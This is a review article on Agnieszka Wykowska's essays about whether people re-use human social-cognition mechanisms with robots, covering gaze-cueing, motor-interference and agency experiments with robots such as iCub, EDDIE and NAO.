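# Agnieszka Wykowska's essays on robots and the flexibility of human social cognition

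## What the two essays argue

Agnieszka Wykowska is a cognitive neuroscientist who studies how people perceive, predict and act with robots. She leads the Social Cognition in Human-Robot Interaction unit at the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa. The institute's page *Agnieszka Wykowska* also lists her as editor-in-chief of the *International Journal of Social Robotics*. From 2017 to 2022 she ran InStance, a project funded by the European Research Council on whether and when people treat robots as having minds.

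Much of social robotics aims to build assistants and companions for hospitals, schools and care homes. Two of Wykowska's review essays instead discuss robots as instruments for studying the people who interact with them. In "Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition" (2020), she argues from published experiments that adults deal with human-like robots partly through mental mechanisms they developed for dealing with one another. In "Robots as Mirrors of the Human Mind" (2021), she describes the ways a robot can serve as a research tool.

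### The concepts

Social cognition means the mental processes by which people perceive, attend to, predict and interpret other agents. *Mind Meets Machine* (Cross and Ramsey, 2021), a critical survey of research on people and machines, defines it more narrowly, as the processes people use when they think about and interact with other people. Wykowska asks whether those same processes also operate with robots. Her central idea is re-use, meaning that a mechanism that developed for dealing with humans also operates when the agent is a robot. Flexibility is the capacity of social cognition to take in new kinds of agent by re-use.

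These mechanisms range from fairly automatic reactions to deliberate reasoning. Motor resonance is the activation of a person's own action system while they watch another agent act. Experimenters often detect it through interference, as Wykowska, Chaminade and Cheng explain in an earlier review, *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* (2016). When a participant swings an arm while watching another agent's arm swing at right angles to it, the participant's movement is less steady than when both arms move the same way.

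Joint attention occurs when two agents attend to the same thing because one has followed the other's gaze or gesture. The standard laboratory test is the gaze-cueing procedure. A face appears in the middle of a screen and its eyes turn to one side. A target then appears, either where the face is looking or elsewhere, and the participant responds to it as fast as possible. The gaze-cueing effect is how much longer, in milliseconds, participants take to respond when the target appears elsewhere than when it appears where the face is looking. A positive number means that the eyes drew the participant's attention. Psychologists adapted the procedure from an older one in which the cue could be a plain arrow, and an objection discussed below is based on this history.

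The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In an example from the summary of Wykowska's Italian Institute of Technology project, *Intentional stance for social attunement*, someone looks at a glass of water and reaches towards it, and an onlooker assumes that the person is thirsty and believes that water will help. A driver who expects the car to slow when she presses the brake is instead taking the design stance, because she predicts from how the car works. Mentalizing is working out which particular beliefs, desires or intentions lie behind an agent's behaviour. For Wykowska, it presupposes the intentional stance, since one has to treat something as having beliefs before asking which ones it has.

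The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's actions and their outcomes. The 2020 essay does not discuss it, but Wykowska's group has since studied how it changes when people act together with robots.

### The 2020 essay: a claim about the mind

In this essay, Wykowska asks whether robots elicit mechanisms of social cognition similar to those that other humans elicit. She reviews existing studies that used robots, or pictures and films of them, in psychological tasks, and reports no new experiment. She concentrates on studies that directly compare robots with humans. She discusses, in turn, perception, the representation of actions, attention, and reasoning about the motives behind behaviour.

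On perception, Wykowska reports that people are about equally sensitive to natural movement in robot and human characters, although robot faces produce less activity in brain areas for emotional resonance. On action, an industrial robot arm did not produce motor interference in one experiment, but a humanoid robot did in another. On attention, people shift their gaze and attention with a robot's, as strongly as with a human's in some studies and less strongly in others. The evidence on motives is the least favourable to re-use. Brain imaging has found mentalizing areas active only when participants believed they were playing against a human, although studies of how people describe robots have found mental-state language fairly often.

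Wykowska concludes from this that the mechanisms of adult social cognition are "sufficiently flexible to be re-used for robotic agents", but she attaches conditions that narrow the claim considerably.

The robot must bear some resemblance to a human, but Wykowska does not say how much or in what respect. In one study she cites, the decisive feature was a human-like arrangement of joints, while in others how the figure moved mattered more than its shape. Without a measure of resemblance, it is hard to predict which robots the conclusion covers.

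Wykowska's argument also concerns adult brains. She writes that flexibility may need time to develop, relying on an experiment in which infants of 10 and 12 months watched humans and robots look towards objects. Both age groups followed both kinds of gaze, but only the 12-month-olds anticipated an object at the place, and only after a human had looked there. The experiment is decent evidence that infants come to expect something from human gaze that they do not expect from a robot's. It is weaker evidence that flexibility arrives later, because infants of both ages already followed the robot's gaze and the study included no older group in which the difference disappeared.

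Wykowska writes that applying social norms and, in some cases, mentalizing may be specific to interactions with other humans. She suggests that the mixed findings on mentalizing, mentioned above, arise partly because the studies measured it differently. One team recorded brain activity during a game, while others asked people to rate pictures or explain behaviour in writing. She mentions social norms only in her closing remarks, and the studies she reviews do not address them. She also calls for the same protocols to be repeated with different robots, in case some of the effects are due to the shape of one robot.

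The conclusion is more optimistic about how people respond to robots than the premise of Wykowska's InStance grant. According to the project's objectives in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, people tend not to attune socially to artificial agents because they take such agents to have no mental states. The 2016 review shows how both could be true. In it, Wykowska and colleagues concluded that low-level processes such as motor resonance still occur when a robot replaces a human, while higher-order processes depend on whether people take the agent to be natural or artificial. They added that beliefs about the agent can alter even early stages of attention. The 2020 essay keeps most of this picture but shifts the emphasis from the contrast between levels to the flexibility of the system as a whole, with exceptions among the higher-order processes.

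### The 2021 essay: a claim about method

"Robots as Mirrors of the Human Mind" depends less on whether that argument is right. It describes several ways researchers can use robots.

The most familiar is the robot as a physically present stimulus. Researchers who study social interaction have to trade naturalness against control. Two people in a room behave naturally but never act the same way twice, while a picture on a screen is perfectly repeatable but puts no one in the room. A humanoid robot shares the participant's space and still does what the program specifies. The 2016 review had already made this case and called the result "a perfect compromise between ecological validity and experimental control". Her group was more modest in *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition in interactive scenarios* (Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2024),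 conceding that people still perceive robots as robots and that virtual reality allows for characters who look and behave more like humans.

This kind of control also lets researchers investigate questions that are otherwise hard to study. An experimenter can vary one element of a robot's movement, such as the delay before it turns its head, while holding everything else constant. Human actors cannot do this because their timing and movement vary even when they try to repeat themselves exactly.

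Third, researchers can use robots to study what people count as human. By adding or removing one human-like feature at a time, they can find out which features people rely on to decide what kind of thing they are looking at. People use some of these cues without being aware of it. In experiments that the 2016 review describes, participants could tell better than chance whether a person or a program had set the timing of a robot's movements, but could not say how they knew.

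The remaining use of robots is as working models of cognition, which the 2016 review mentioned but expressly set aside. The researcher builds a theory of some mental process into a robot and watches what the robot does. Because the theory has to control cameras and joints, it must specify the intermediate steps, such as those between hearing a word and turning towards an object.

Morse, Benitez and colleagues (2015), in *Posture Affects How Robots and Infants Map Words to Objects*, did this with iCub, the child-sized humanoid robot that Wykowska also uses in most of her experiments. They asked how an infant attaches a new name to the right object. They gave the robot three linked networks, for words, for visual objects and for its own posture (the angles of its eyes, head and torso). The word and object networks were not directly connected, so the robot could link a name to an object only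 through a posture it had associated with both.

In the basic task, the robot saw one object on its left and another on its right, twice each, so that each object was paired with a different posture. With both objects out of sight, the experimenter then drew the robot's attention to where the target object had been and said "modi". The robot saw both objects again, then had to pick out the modi when they were side by side in a new place. Over 20 runs, it chose correctly on 71% of tests, compared with 50% expected by chance. Morse and colleagues then repeated the task, changing only whether the robot sat or stood when it heard the name, so that this differed from when it had looked at the objects. The name was now linked to a posture that matched neither object, and performance fell to chance.

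Infant studies had already shown that consistent location helps children learn names. Nobody had tested posture directly, so the model's prediction was new, and Morse and colleagues tested it with 64 toddlers of about 16 months. Each child sat or stood on a parent's lap while an experimenter showed two toys, hid them in buckets, tapped one bucket and said the name. Toddlers whose posture stayed the same chose the right toy 71% of the time. Those who changed posture for the naming chose it 41% of the time, which did not differ reliably from chance.

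The robot did not fully match the toddlers in a harder version, where the experimenter named the target while it lay where the other toy had been. Toddlers chose the wrong toy more often than chance would predict, but the robot did not do so reliably, perhaps because infants' memory of the earlier location is stronger than the memory built into the model. The near-identical percentages are weaker evidence than the pattern, because the robot's scores come from the learning rate that best fitted the children's data, while the pattern also held at a higher rate. The finding that posture affects toddlers does not depend on the model.

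The toddlers in this study never met a robot, so the result would stand even if people had never re-used a social mechanism for a machine. This shows most clearly how the essays differ. The 2020 essay makes a claim about the mind that experiments could refute, while the 2021 essay mainly recommends a method, which is judged by the results it produces. The essays are still connected, because a robot can stand in for a human partner only to the extent that people handle the two in similar ways. If people used quite separate mechanisms for robots, an experiment on joint attention with iCub would be informative about how people interact with robots but much less so about how they interact with each other. Using robots as stand-ins therefore relies on the 2020 thesis. Using them as models does not, and using them to find out what people count as human works whether or not people treat robots like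 humans.

### From the same effect to a flexible mind

The argument of the 2020 essay has a simple skeleton:

1. In some task, a robot produces the same effect on people as a human does.
2. So people re-use the same mechanism for both.
3. So human social cognition is flexible.

To show that a robot and a human produce the same effect, researchers need to test both in the same task, which many studies don't do. Wykowska points out that some experiments found gaze cueing with iCub but had no human condition, so they can't show whether a human would have produced an equally large effect. Researchers also need enough data to rule out any difference that matters, because an experiment that finds no difference may be too small to detect one. Wykowska suspects low statistical power in a study that found no reflexive response to either human or robot gaze.

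The hardest step is inferring a mechanism from an effect. A gaze-cueing effect is a difference between two response times, and more than one process could produce it. Cross and Ramsey cite the 2020 essay when they warn that talk of "reused" social systems can go beyond what such comparisons demonstrate. They observe that arrows shift attention in much the same way as eyes do, yet nobody concludes that people treat arrows as social partners. A robot's eyes may shift attention because they point somewhere. The same mechanism would then operate for robots and humans, but it would be general attention, not a specifically social mechanism that people reuse for robots.

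A non-social control such as an arrow would help, as would evidence that the response depends on believing the cue comes from an agent. Wykowska has evidence of this dependence, since people's beliefs about who controls a face's eyes can change the size of the gaze-cueing effect. Recordings closer to the mechanism would also help, like those in Brown University's *Brain-computer interface study sheds light on neural activity during observation* (2026), where individual neurons in people's motor cortex responded less to watched actions as the hand looked less human.

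If people re-use a social mechanism for robots, that counts as flexibility on the definition above, provided that robots really are a new kind of agent for the mechanism. Cross and Ramsey give a reason to doubt that they are. Engineers build social robots to look or behave like humans, and Cross and Ramsey write that even putting a pair of eyes on a cardboard box nearly guarantees some similarity to the way people process each other. A mechanism that responds to eyes may therefore respond to a robot's eyes without having adapted, simply because it doesn't distinguish them from human ones. Wykowska's own wording allows this reading, since she says at one point that robots seem to have "hijacked" mechanisms meant for natural beings. To tell flexibility from a failure to discriminate, one would want evidence that people respond socially to a robot while registering that it is a robot, and that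 they still do so when it resembles a human less.

Cross and Ramsey also object that such work is almost impossible to falsify when the only alternative hypothesis is that responses to robots and to humans do not overlap at all. The objection is fair against a loose version of the thesis, in which a response to robots can count as a sign of flexibility whether it is equal to, smaller than or larger than the response to humans. It is less fair to the essay's treatment of mentalizing, where Wykowska accepts the absence of a response as evidence against re-use.

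None of these steps leads to plasticity, which is lasting change in a mechanism through development or experience. In *A Theoretical Framework for the Study of Adult Cognitive Plasticity*, Lövdén, Bäckman and colleagues (2010) use language to distinguish plasticity from flexibility. An English speaker who follows a conversation in English, adjusting from easy sentences to hard ones, shows flexibility, because they are using an existing range of abilities. Learning English from nothing takes plasticity, because it extends that range. They use the term "plasticity" only when the brain's structure changes, for example through new or stronger connections between neurons. An adult who follows a robot's gaze on first meeting it shows flexibility at most, because there has been no time for lasting change.

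Evidence for plasticity would have to come from repeated contact. The results that Cross and Ramsey mention are mixed. In one experiment, people at first imitated a human hand more readily than a robotic claw, but the difference disappeared after repeated exposure to the claw. In another, repeated social interaction with a small robot, Cozmo, did not change people's empathy towards it. Even the claw result shows only that repeated exposure alters a response. Comparing humans and robots in a single session cannot show whether such a change lasts or whether the underlying mechanism also changes.

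## Comparing human and robot stimuli on screens and in scanners

### Watching robots move

In *An interference effect of observed biological movement on action*, Kilner, Paulignan and Blakemore (2003) used the arm-swinging test of motor interference and had participants watch either another person or a robot arm. Watching a person make conflicting movements disturbed the participants' own movements, but the experimenters found no evidence that watching the robot arm did. *How instructions modify perception* describes one explanation for the interference, which is that watching and performing a movement activate some of the same premotor areas, so the two movements blend and people's arms drift in the direction of the movement they are watching.

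In 2004 Oztop and colleagues replaced the industrial arm with a humanoid robot, which Wykowska reports interfered about as much as a human did. Because the two robots were different machines tested in different experiments, comparing them cannot separate the effect of a robot's shape from that of its movement. According to *Observation and imitation of actions performed by humans, androids, and robots*, most studies with robots did not vary shape and movement systematically, though some later ones did. *Robotic movement preferentially engages the action observation network* (Cross, Liepelt and colleagues, 2011) cites one experiment in which a human actor interfered less when moving at a constant speed, and another in which a robot interfered more when it moved like a human. *Moving Just Like You* (Kupferberg, Huber and colleagues, 2012) compared several aspects of an agent's appearance and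 movement, and Wykowska reports that the critical one was a human-like arrangement of joints.

Researchers have also looked for motor resonance in the brain. The action observation network is a set of premotor, parietal and visual regions that are active when people watch someone act. Parts of it, often called the mirror system, are also active when people perform the action themselves. Wykowska and colleagues describe an early positron emission tomography (PET) study in which researchers found a stronger premotor response to a human than to a robot and concluded that this area mirrors only biological actions. Later functional MRI studies contradicted that conclusion. The difference may be due to the robot used in the early study or to PET, an older technique that allows fewer comparisons.

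In 2007 Gazzola and colleagues showed people a human hand and a robotic hand performing simple actions, such as grasping a cup, and found that the mirror system responded similarly to both. Wykowska adds that this held as long as the same action was not repeated over many trials. In *How attitudes generated by humanoid robots shape human brain activity*, activation patterns were also very similar whether participants watched a person or iCub.

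Gazzola's robotic hand differed from the human one in both shape and movement, and Cross and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the two. They filmed a professional breakdancer dancing naturally and "dancing the robot", then showed the clips to 22 people in a scanner. Premotor, parietal and temporal regions responded more strongly to the robotic style. In a second experiment with 23 new participants, they added a Lego action figure, posed frame by frame to match the dancer in both styles. The robotic style again produced the stronger response, whether the dancer or the Lego figure performed it.

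This contradicted the prevailing view. *Action observation and robotic agents* (Press, 2011) describes the network as biologically tuned, meaning that it responds more to human movement than to other movement. Some researchers had taken a strong response as a sign that the observer sees the actor as "like me". It is hard to believe that observers see a dancer moving stiffly, one limb at a time, in this way.

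Cross and colleagues consider several explanations, including attention, the memory test that participants had to do, and prediction error. If the network constantly predicts how a movement will continue, it should respond more to unfamiliar movements, which are harder to predict. *Going Beyond the "Synthetic Method"* offers a similar explanation for why visual areas respond more to a humanoid robot's actions than to the same actions by a human.

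If this is right, the same network operates for human and robotic movement, as re-use requires, but its level of activity is a poor measure of how socially people are responding. The study also used no actual robot. The robotic movement was one dancer's impression of a robot and the figure was a toy, so the finding is about stiff, unfamiliar motion.

Results for emotional expressions are similarly mixed. In a 2010 study Wykowska describes, Chaminade and colleagues found that people rated anger and disgust as more intense on a human face than on a robot's. The robot's expressions produced more activity in perceptual brain areas than the human's did, and less in areas linked to emotional resonance. Wykowska suggests that people may need extra processing to recognise an unfamiliar robot's face as a face.

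### Gaze, and who is behind it

In *I See What You Mean*, Wiese, Wykowska and colleagues (2012) tested whether a robot's gaze directs attention as a human's does, and whether this depends on what people believe about the robot. They used photographs of a woman's face and of EDDIE, a humanoid robot from the Technical University of Munich, and edited the eyes to look left, right or straight ahead. Half a second after the eyes moved, an F or a T appeared on one side, and participants pressed a key to identify it. The letter appeared where the face was looking as often as on the opposite side, so gaze direction did not predict its position.

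In the first experiment, participants were simply told that they would see a human or a robot. Among the 23 people analyzed, the gaze-cueing effect was 14 ms for the human face and 5 ms for the robot. Both effects were reliable, and so was the difference between them. That difference could have come from the photographs, for example if the robot's eyes were harder to read.

In the second experiment, Wiese and colleagues therefore kept the photographs but changed the instructions. One group heard that a human was controlling the robot's eyes, and the other heard that the woman was a human-like mannequin. The analysis covered 47 people across the two groups.

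| What participants heard | Effect for the human face | Effect for the robot face |
|---|---|---|
| A human and a robot (first experiment) | 14 ms | 5 ms |
| A human, and a robot whose eyes a human controls | 14 ms | 15 ms |
| A human-like mannequin and a robot | 4 ms | 4 ms |

The robot's eyes had as strong an effect as the woman's when participants thought a person was moving them. The woman's eyes had only as weak an effect as the robot's when participants thought she was a mannequin. The pattern held in another experiment, in which participants reported the letter's position instead of its identity. The effects were small relative to a typical response time of about 450 ms, but the change of belief accounts for roughly two-thirds of the largest ones.

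Wiese and colleagues conclude that gaze cueing has two components. A reflex weakly shifts attention to wherever the eyes point, and the belief that the gazer has intentions strengthens the shift. Follow-up studies found corresponding differences in the brain's attention-related electrical activity and, using functional MRI, in the temporo-parietal junction, a region involved in both redirecting attention and mentalizing.

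Other beliefs about a face seem to matter less. In *Mental state attribution and the gaze cueing effect*, Cole, Smith and Atkinson (2015) used a method from animal research, placing barriers between the gazer and the target. In their first experiment, participants saw photographs of a woman looking out of a cardboard box with doors at its sides. The experimenters told them that she could see the target letters only when the doors were open. Her gaze shifted participants' attention either way. The result was the same when participants had to spot a change on a screen, and when a real person sat opposite them between two barriers.

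The three analyses included only 36, 18 and 16 people, so they could have missed a modest difference. In the first, though, the effect was if anything slightly larger with the doors closed. A more important limitation is that Cole and colleagues varied what a human gazer could see, whereas Wiese and colleagues varied whether the gazer had a mind at all. People might take the intentional stance towards the woman in the box without working out what she can see each time she turns her head.

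Cole and colleagues explain both sets of results with a learned routine. People so often find something worth seeing where others are looking that gaze comes to trigger a shift of attention automatically. Deliberate control can make this shift less likely. Suppose each shift saves 15 ms. If shifts happen on 90% of trials, the average saving is 13.5 ms. If a belief reduces the rate to 50%, the average falls to 7.5 ms, even though the routine has not changed.

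Cole and colleagues' theory implies that beliefs should matter mainly when it is unclear where the eyes are pointing. The gaze direction in Wiese's photographs was clear, so Cole and colleagues have to assume that beliefs about intention have a stronger influence than beliefs about what someone can see. They offer no independent evidence for this.

Smith later co-authored *Mental State Attributions Mediate the Gaze Cueing Effect* (Morgan, Freeth and Smith, 2018), which did find an effect of what the gazer can see. Participants first watched videos of an actor who could see through sunglasses of one colour but not another. They then had to spot changes on a screen while a photograph showed him looking towards one corner. When he wore the glasses he could see through, they noticed 66% of changes where he was looking and 54% elsewhere. With the other glasses, the figures were 57% and 54%, which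 did not differ reliably. Morgan and colleagues suggest that a belief about the face itself can act quickly enough to affect attention, whereas people may work out the consequences of a barrier too late. The sample of 30 was again small, but the result makes it harder to treat Wiese's finding as an oddity.

In *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent*, Hechler, Tidoni and colleagues (2025) asked whether such beliefs still matter when the alternative to a human is an AI. They recruited 170 people online and analysed data from 125. Participants watched a human-looking virtual character look at three toy blocks and judged whether it was asking for one or only inspecting them. For half the session they believed its eye movements were modelled on recordings of people, and for the other half that an AI had generated them.

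Eye contact had a large effect, with participants offering a block on 87% of trials with it and 51% without. Their belief about the character had no overall effect, but it did interact with the gaze signals. When the signals were mixed, participants saw slightly more requests in the human condition. For example, when the character looked at the same block twice without making eye contact, they offered it on 61.4% of trials in the human condition and 59.9% in the AI condition. None of these differences was significant on its own, and neither was the interaction when Hechler and colleagues analysed each half of the session separately.

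The study measured a considered judgement, so it does not contradict Wiese's result about rapid shifts of attention. Asking whether a character wants help also encourages people to treat it as having intentions, whoever or whatever controls it. Even in the human condition, nobody was supposed to be looking at the participant at that moment. Hechler and colleagues also suggest that people may now take the intentional stance towards AI without meaning to, as the perceived gap between humans and machines narrows. If so, the 2012 results might partly reflect what people expected of a robot at the time, and researchers could check this by repeating the original experiment.

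### Evidence from children

Wykowska's suggestion that flexibility takes time to develop draws on an infant study by Okumura and colleagues. The 12-month-olds in the study anticipated an object where a human had looked but not where a robot had. The experimenters drew the infants' attention back to the centre of the screen before measuring this anticipation, so the result was not just due to their eyes staying where the human had looked.

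Okumura and colleagues suggest that infants may expect human gaze, but not robot gaze, to communicate something. They also acknowledge simpler explanations: infants have seen many more human faces than robots, and may have learned that interesting things tend to appear where people look. Such learning closely resembles the learned routine in Cole's theory and requires no understanding of what the gazer has in mind.

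Neuroscience News' *Children Read Intent in Human Eyes but Not in Robots* describes a 2026 experiment by Manzi and colleagues with 58 Italian children aged 3 to 5. The children watched videos of a human and a robot each looking at one of two objects, then said which object the human or robot preferred and which they liked themselves. They consistently inferred a preference from the human's gaze but not from the robot's. Neither gaze affected which object the children liked. Children who attributed more mental states to the human were better at identifying the human's preference, but there was no such relationship for the robot.

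Because the two studies measured different things, the lack of more flexibility by age five doesn't rule out that it simply needs time to develop. An infant can follow a robot's eyes without any idea of what the robot wants, and a preschooler who doesn't infer a preference from a robot's gaze may still understand the robot perfectly well. Together, the studies suggest that children respond to a robot's gaze well before they treat it as evidence of what the robot wants, if they ever do.

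### Is the mechanism social?

In Wiese's experiments too, a robot's eyes may shift attention only because they point somewhere, as an arrow does. Cole and colleagues note that even a glove with eyes on it shifts attention. Cross and Ramsey want researchers to look beyond social cognition for explanations. They complain that researchers have mostly compared robots with humans, as if a robot were "a human wearing a tin suit", when robots also have much in common with tools and other objects. Psychologists understand object perception, attention and memory better than social cognition, so theories from those fields could give more precise predictions about robots. A study might compare people's responses to a robot with their responses to a human and to a tool, and test which they resemble more.

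The belief effects are the best reply to the arrow objection. Participants saw the same photograph of EDDIE whether they thought a person or a machine was moving its eyes. A mechanism sensitive only to direction would have produced the same effect both times, but the effect was 15 ms in one case and 5 ms in the other. Wiese and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ristic and Kingstone, in which a drawing that could be seen as either a face or a car shifted attention only when participants believed it was a face.

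This reply does not rule out general attention as the explanation, since attention may itself depend on how useful people expect a cue to be. In a study by Abubshait and Wiese that Wykowska describes, the gaze-cueing effect depended on whether a face looked towards the target 80% of the time or half the time, not on whether the face was human or robotic. People who think a person is controlling a robot's eyes may likewise expect its gaze to be more useful. An experiment could test this by telling participants that either a person or a program was controlling an arrow. If the belief made as much difference with an arrow as with a robot's eyes, it would be hard to call the mechanism specific to faces.

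Even if the reply succeeds, it creates a problem for re-use. In Wiese's experiments, the robot's gaze had as large an effect as the human's only when participants believed a human was controlling the robot. When they took it for a machine, it had about the same effect as a mannequin. The part of the effect that is most plausibly social was therefore largely missing when people thought of the robot as a robot. The 4 or 5 ms that remained is the part that general attention explains most easily. So the strongest evidence that gaze cueing is partly social is also evidence that it is not fully re-used for machines, at least for photographs of this one robot.

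### Looks, motion and belief

The contrast between Kilner's robot arm and Oztop's humanoid fits Wykowska's condition that a robot must bear some resemblance to a human. Other results fit it less well. In the scanner study by Cross and colleagues, the less human-like movement produced the stronger response, and in Wiese's experiments the decisive factor was what participants believed rather than any feature of the robot.

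Martini and colleagues varied appearance directly by blending human and robot faces. Targets usually appeared on the side opposite the face's gaze, so participants benefited from attending to that side. They managed this with fully human and fully robotic faces, but blended faces still drew their attention in the direction of gaze. If resemblance to a human determined the effect, the fully human face should have been the hardest to ignore.

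People also respond similarly to humans and robots when they interpret gaze deliberately. In *The temporal context of eye contact influences perceptions of communicative intent* (2025), Caruana, Hechler and colleagues gave 137 people a task like Hechler's, with a human-looking character and one modelled on iCub. For both characters, participants were most likely to see a request when the character looked at a block, made eye contact and looked at the same block again. However, Caruana and colleagues note that in some of their other experiments, only human gaze helped people predict an action.

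Wykowska's condition would fit more of the results if it required a robot to resemble a human in whatever feature the task depends on, such as joints for arm movements or eyes for gaze. But it would then no longer be a condition about overall appearance, and it would still leave out belief. These experiments also cannot show how little resemblance is enough, because most of them used robots with a recognisable face, hand or body. The industrial arm in Kilner's experiment had the least human shape of the machines in the movement studies and produced no detectable interference, but nobody in that experiment saw a humanoid make the same movements.

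## Experiments with a robot in the room

### Why Wykowska prefers a physical robot

In most of the experiments above, people looked at photographs or films that did not respond to them. A robot in the room is physically present, can repeat the same behaviour, and can react in real time. If it has cameras in its eyes, it can find the participant's eyes and turn towards them. It can also handle the same objects as the participant, which a character in virtual reality cannot.

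In *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition*, Wykowska's group rates humanoid robots as highly as screens and virtual reality for experimental control, and higher than both for how well results are likely to generalise to everyday life.

These ratings are the group's own judgements. Achieving that control takes work because humanoid robots respond to commands after a varying delay and are less precise than industrial or surgical robots. The group recommends measuring the delay over many trials and adjusting the experiment's timing to fit. It also repeated two of its Genoa experiments in Singapore, using another iCub with the same programmed behaviour, and reports that the results held.

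A robot's moving head also makes results harder to compare with those from screen experiments. Eyes on a screen usually jump from one position to another, so the delay before the target appears has a clear starting point. A robot's head takes time to turn, so researchers have to decide whether to measure that delay from the start or the end of the movement.

### Eye contact with iCub

In *On the role of eye contact in gaze cueing* (2018), Kompatsiari, Ciardo and colleagues asked whether eye contact with a robot changes how strongly its gaze then directs attention. Participants sat facing iCub across a desk, with a screen on either side of the robot. On each trial, iCub opened its eyes and looked either into the participant's eyes or down at the table. It then turned its head towards one of the screens, and a V or a T appeared briefly on one of the two screens. Participants kept their eyes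 on the robot's face and pressed a mouse button to identify the letter.

In the first experiment, the letter was equally likely to appear on either screen. In the second, it usually appeared on the screen iCub was not looking at, so following the robot's gaze was a bad strategy. The delay in the table runs from the start of the 400 ms head movement. Each analysis covered 33 people.

| Letters appearing where iCub looked | Delay before the letter | Gaze-cueing effect after eye contact | Gaze-cueing effect without eye contact |
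|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (first experiment) | 1,000 ms | 29.5 ms | 6.2 ms |
| 25% (second experiment) | 500 ms | −4.7 ms | 9.2 ms |

The 6.2 ms and −4.7 ms effects did not differ reliably from zero. So in the second experiment, eye contact removed the effect, but there is no good evidence that it made people attend to the opposite side.

Kompatsiari and colleagues explain the results with two processes. One is a quick reflex to follow the robot's gaze, which fades within about a second. The other is slower, strategic control. They think eye contact makes this control more likely because it makes the interaction more engaging. In the first experiment, the reflex had faded by the time the letter appeared, unless eye contact had strengthened or prolonged it. In the second, the letter appeared sooner, so the reflex still showed when there had been no eye contact. After eye contact, participants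 suppressed the reflex because following the robot's gaze would usually have misled them.

The two experiments differed in both timing and how useful the robot's gaze was, so they cannot separate these influences alone. Kompatsiari and colleagues cite an earlier iCub experiment that used uninformative gaze and a 500 ms delay, and found a gaze-cueing effect with and without eye contact. At that delay, the effect after eye contact was present when the robot's gaze was uninformative and absent when it was misleading, as expected if people control their attention strategically. Without eye contact, uninformative gaze had an effect at 500 ms but not at 1,000 ms, which fits a fading reflex. Kompatsiari and colleagues had not expected the effect to disappear in the first experiment, however, so they proposed this part of their explanation after seeing the result.

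The results are also hard to explain if people respond to a robot's gaze as they would to an arrow. iCub ended up looking at the same place in both conditions, and its head moved the same distance, down from eye level in one and up from the table in the other. A response to direction alone should not depend on where the robot looked beforehand. General alertness is an unlikely explanation too, because it should speed up responses on both sides.

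Participants rated eye contact as more engaging than no eye contact, at 7.1 versus 5.8 out of 10 in the first experiment and 6.1 versus 5.7 in the second. But people who felt more engaged did not show larger gaze-cueing effects in either experiment. This weakens an explanation based on engagement, although samples of 33 could easily miss a modest correlation. Kompatsiari and colleagues conclude that researchers studying human-robot interaction should not rely on self-reports alone.

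The evidence that physical presence matters comes from versions of the task that showed iCub's face on a screen. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* reports that gaze cueing occurred in these versions whether or not the robot had first looked directly at the participant. This supports Wykowska's preference for a physical robot, but not conclusively, because the physical iCub produced the same pattern in the earlier experiment with the 500 ms delay.

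### Following the participant's gaze

*In natural interaction with embodied robots, we prefer it when they follow* (Willemse and Wykowska, 2019) reports an experiment in which participants first looked at one of two objects on screens beside the robot, and the robot then looked at either the same object or the other one. The robot had two identities, one that followed the participant's gaze on 80% of trials and one that followed it on 20%.

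Mobile eye tracking showed that participants looked back at the robot's face sooner when it had followed their gaze, but only with the robot identity that usually did so. They also liked that identity better. Predictability cannot easily explain this preference, because a robot that looks at the other object 80% of the time is just as predictable. The result suggests that people value having their gaze followed, but the robot would have to be compared with a non-social device, such as a lamp that lights up the chosen object, to show whether they value this response only from something with a face.

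### Does it matter what the robot can see?

In *Can the robot “see” what I see?*, Morillo-Mendez, Stower and colleagues (2023) tested whether people follow a robot's gaze less when something blocks its view. They placed NAO, a small humanoid robot that can turn its head but not its eyes, between two screens. In half of the trial blocks, barriers stood between the robot and the screens. Participants knew that the robot's gaze did not predict where a letter would appear, and the letter appeared only 270 ms after the head began to turn.

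Among the 46 people in the analysis, the median gaze-cueing effect was 13 ms with a clear view and 9 ms with the barriers in place. Both the difference and the remaining effect with the barriers were reliable. Morillo-Mendez and colleagues conclude that people follow a robot's gaze partly because they attribute mental states to it.

Cole's team had found no such reduction when barriers blocked a human's view, even when a real person sat opposite. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the barrier mattered for a robot but not for a human, which we would not expect from simple re-use. Morillo-Mendez and colleagues reconcile the results using Cole's theory, in which beliefs have more influence when gaze is ambiguous. A robot that cannot move its eyes gives a less clear signal than a person. This explanation is plausible, but they did not vary how clear the signal was.

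Participants could also believe that a barrier blocks a robot's view without attributing a mind to the robot. Anyone who knows that NAO has cameras can work out, using only the design stance, that a solid object blocks the cameras' view. The barriers also changed what participants saw, and might have made it harder to shift attention from the robot to the screens. Adding a window to each barrier would help to separate this effect from that of a belief about what the robot can see.

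The sample was also unusual, since 63% of participants had seen NAO before and the same proportion had taken part in research with a robot. Morillo-Mendez and colleagues note that people with technical backgrounds and experience of social robots may be more likely to take the intentional stance towards them.

### Sharing control with a robot

People often feel less in control of an outcome when someone else could also have acted. In 2020 Ciardo and colleagues tested whether a robot partner also reduces this sense of agency. Participants could give up points to stop a balloon from inflating before it burst, and they rated how much control they felt over the outcome. Sharing the task with a robot or another person reduced these ratings, but sharing it with an air pump did not.

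This experiment is better evidence for re-use than the gaze experiments because it included both a human partner and a mechanical device. The results suggest that the robot affected people as a partner, not merely as another piece of equipment. But this argument depends on how well the pump matched the robot in other respects. If the robot's actions were harder to anticipate than the pump's, participants might have felt less control for that reason alone.

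Navare and colleagues (2024) studied joint agency, the sense of controlling an outcome together with a partner. They used behavioural measures and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Participants experienced joint agency with iCub when the researchers presented it as an intentional agent, but not when they presented it as a mechanical artefact. The EEG results suggested that people who saw the robot as intentional predicted the sensory consequences of its actions about as accurately as those of their own.

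How people thought of the agent made the difference, as it did in Wiese's gaze experiments. But in Wiese's experiments, the robot's gaze had the same effect as the human's only when participants believed a person was controlling the robot. If Navare's participants took the intentions to be iCub's own, the result is closer to re-use for a robot as such.

Researchers also measure agency through intentional binding. When people press a button and hear a tone a moment later, they tend to judge the interval as shorter if they pressed the button voluntarily. Many researchers treat this compression as a sign of agency that they can measure without asking people how much control they felt.

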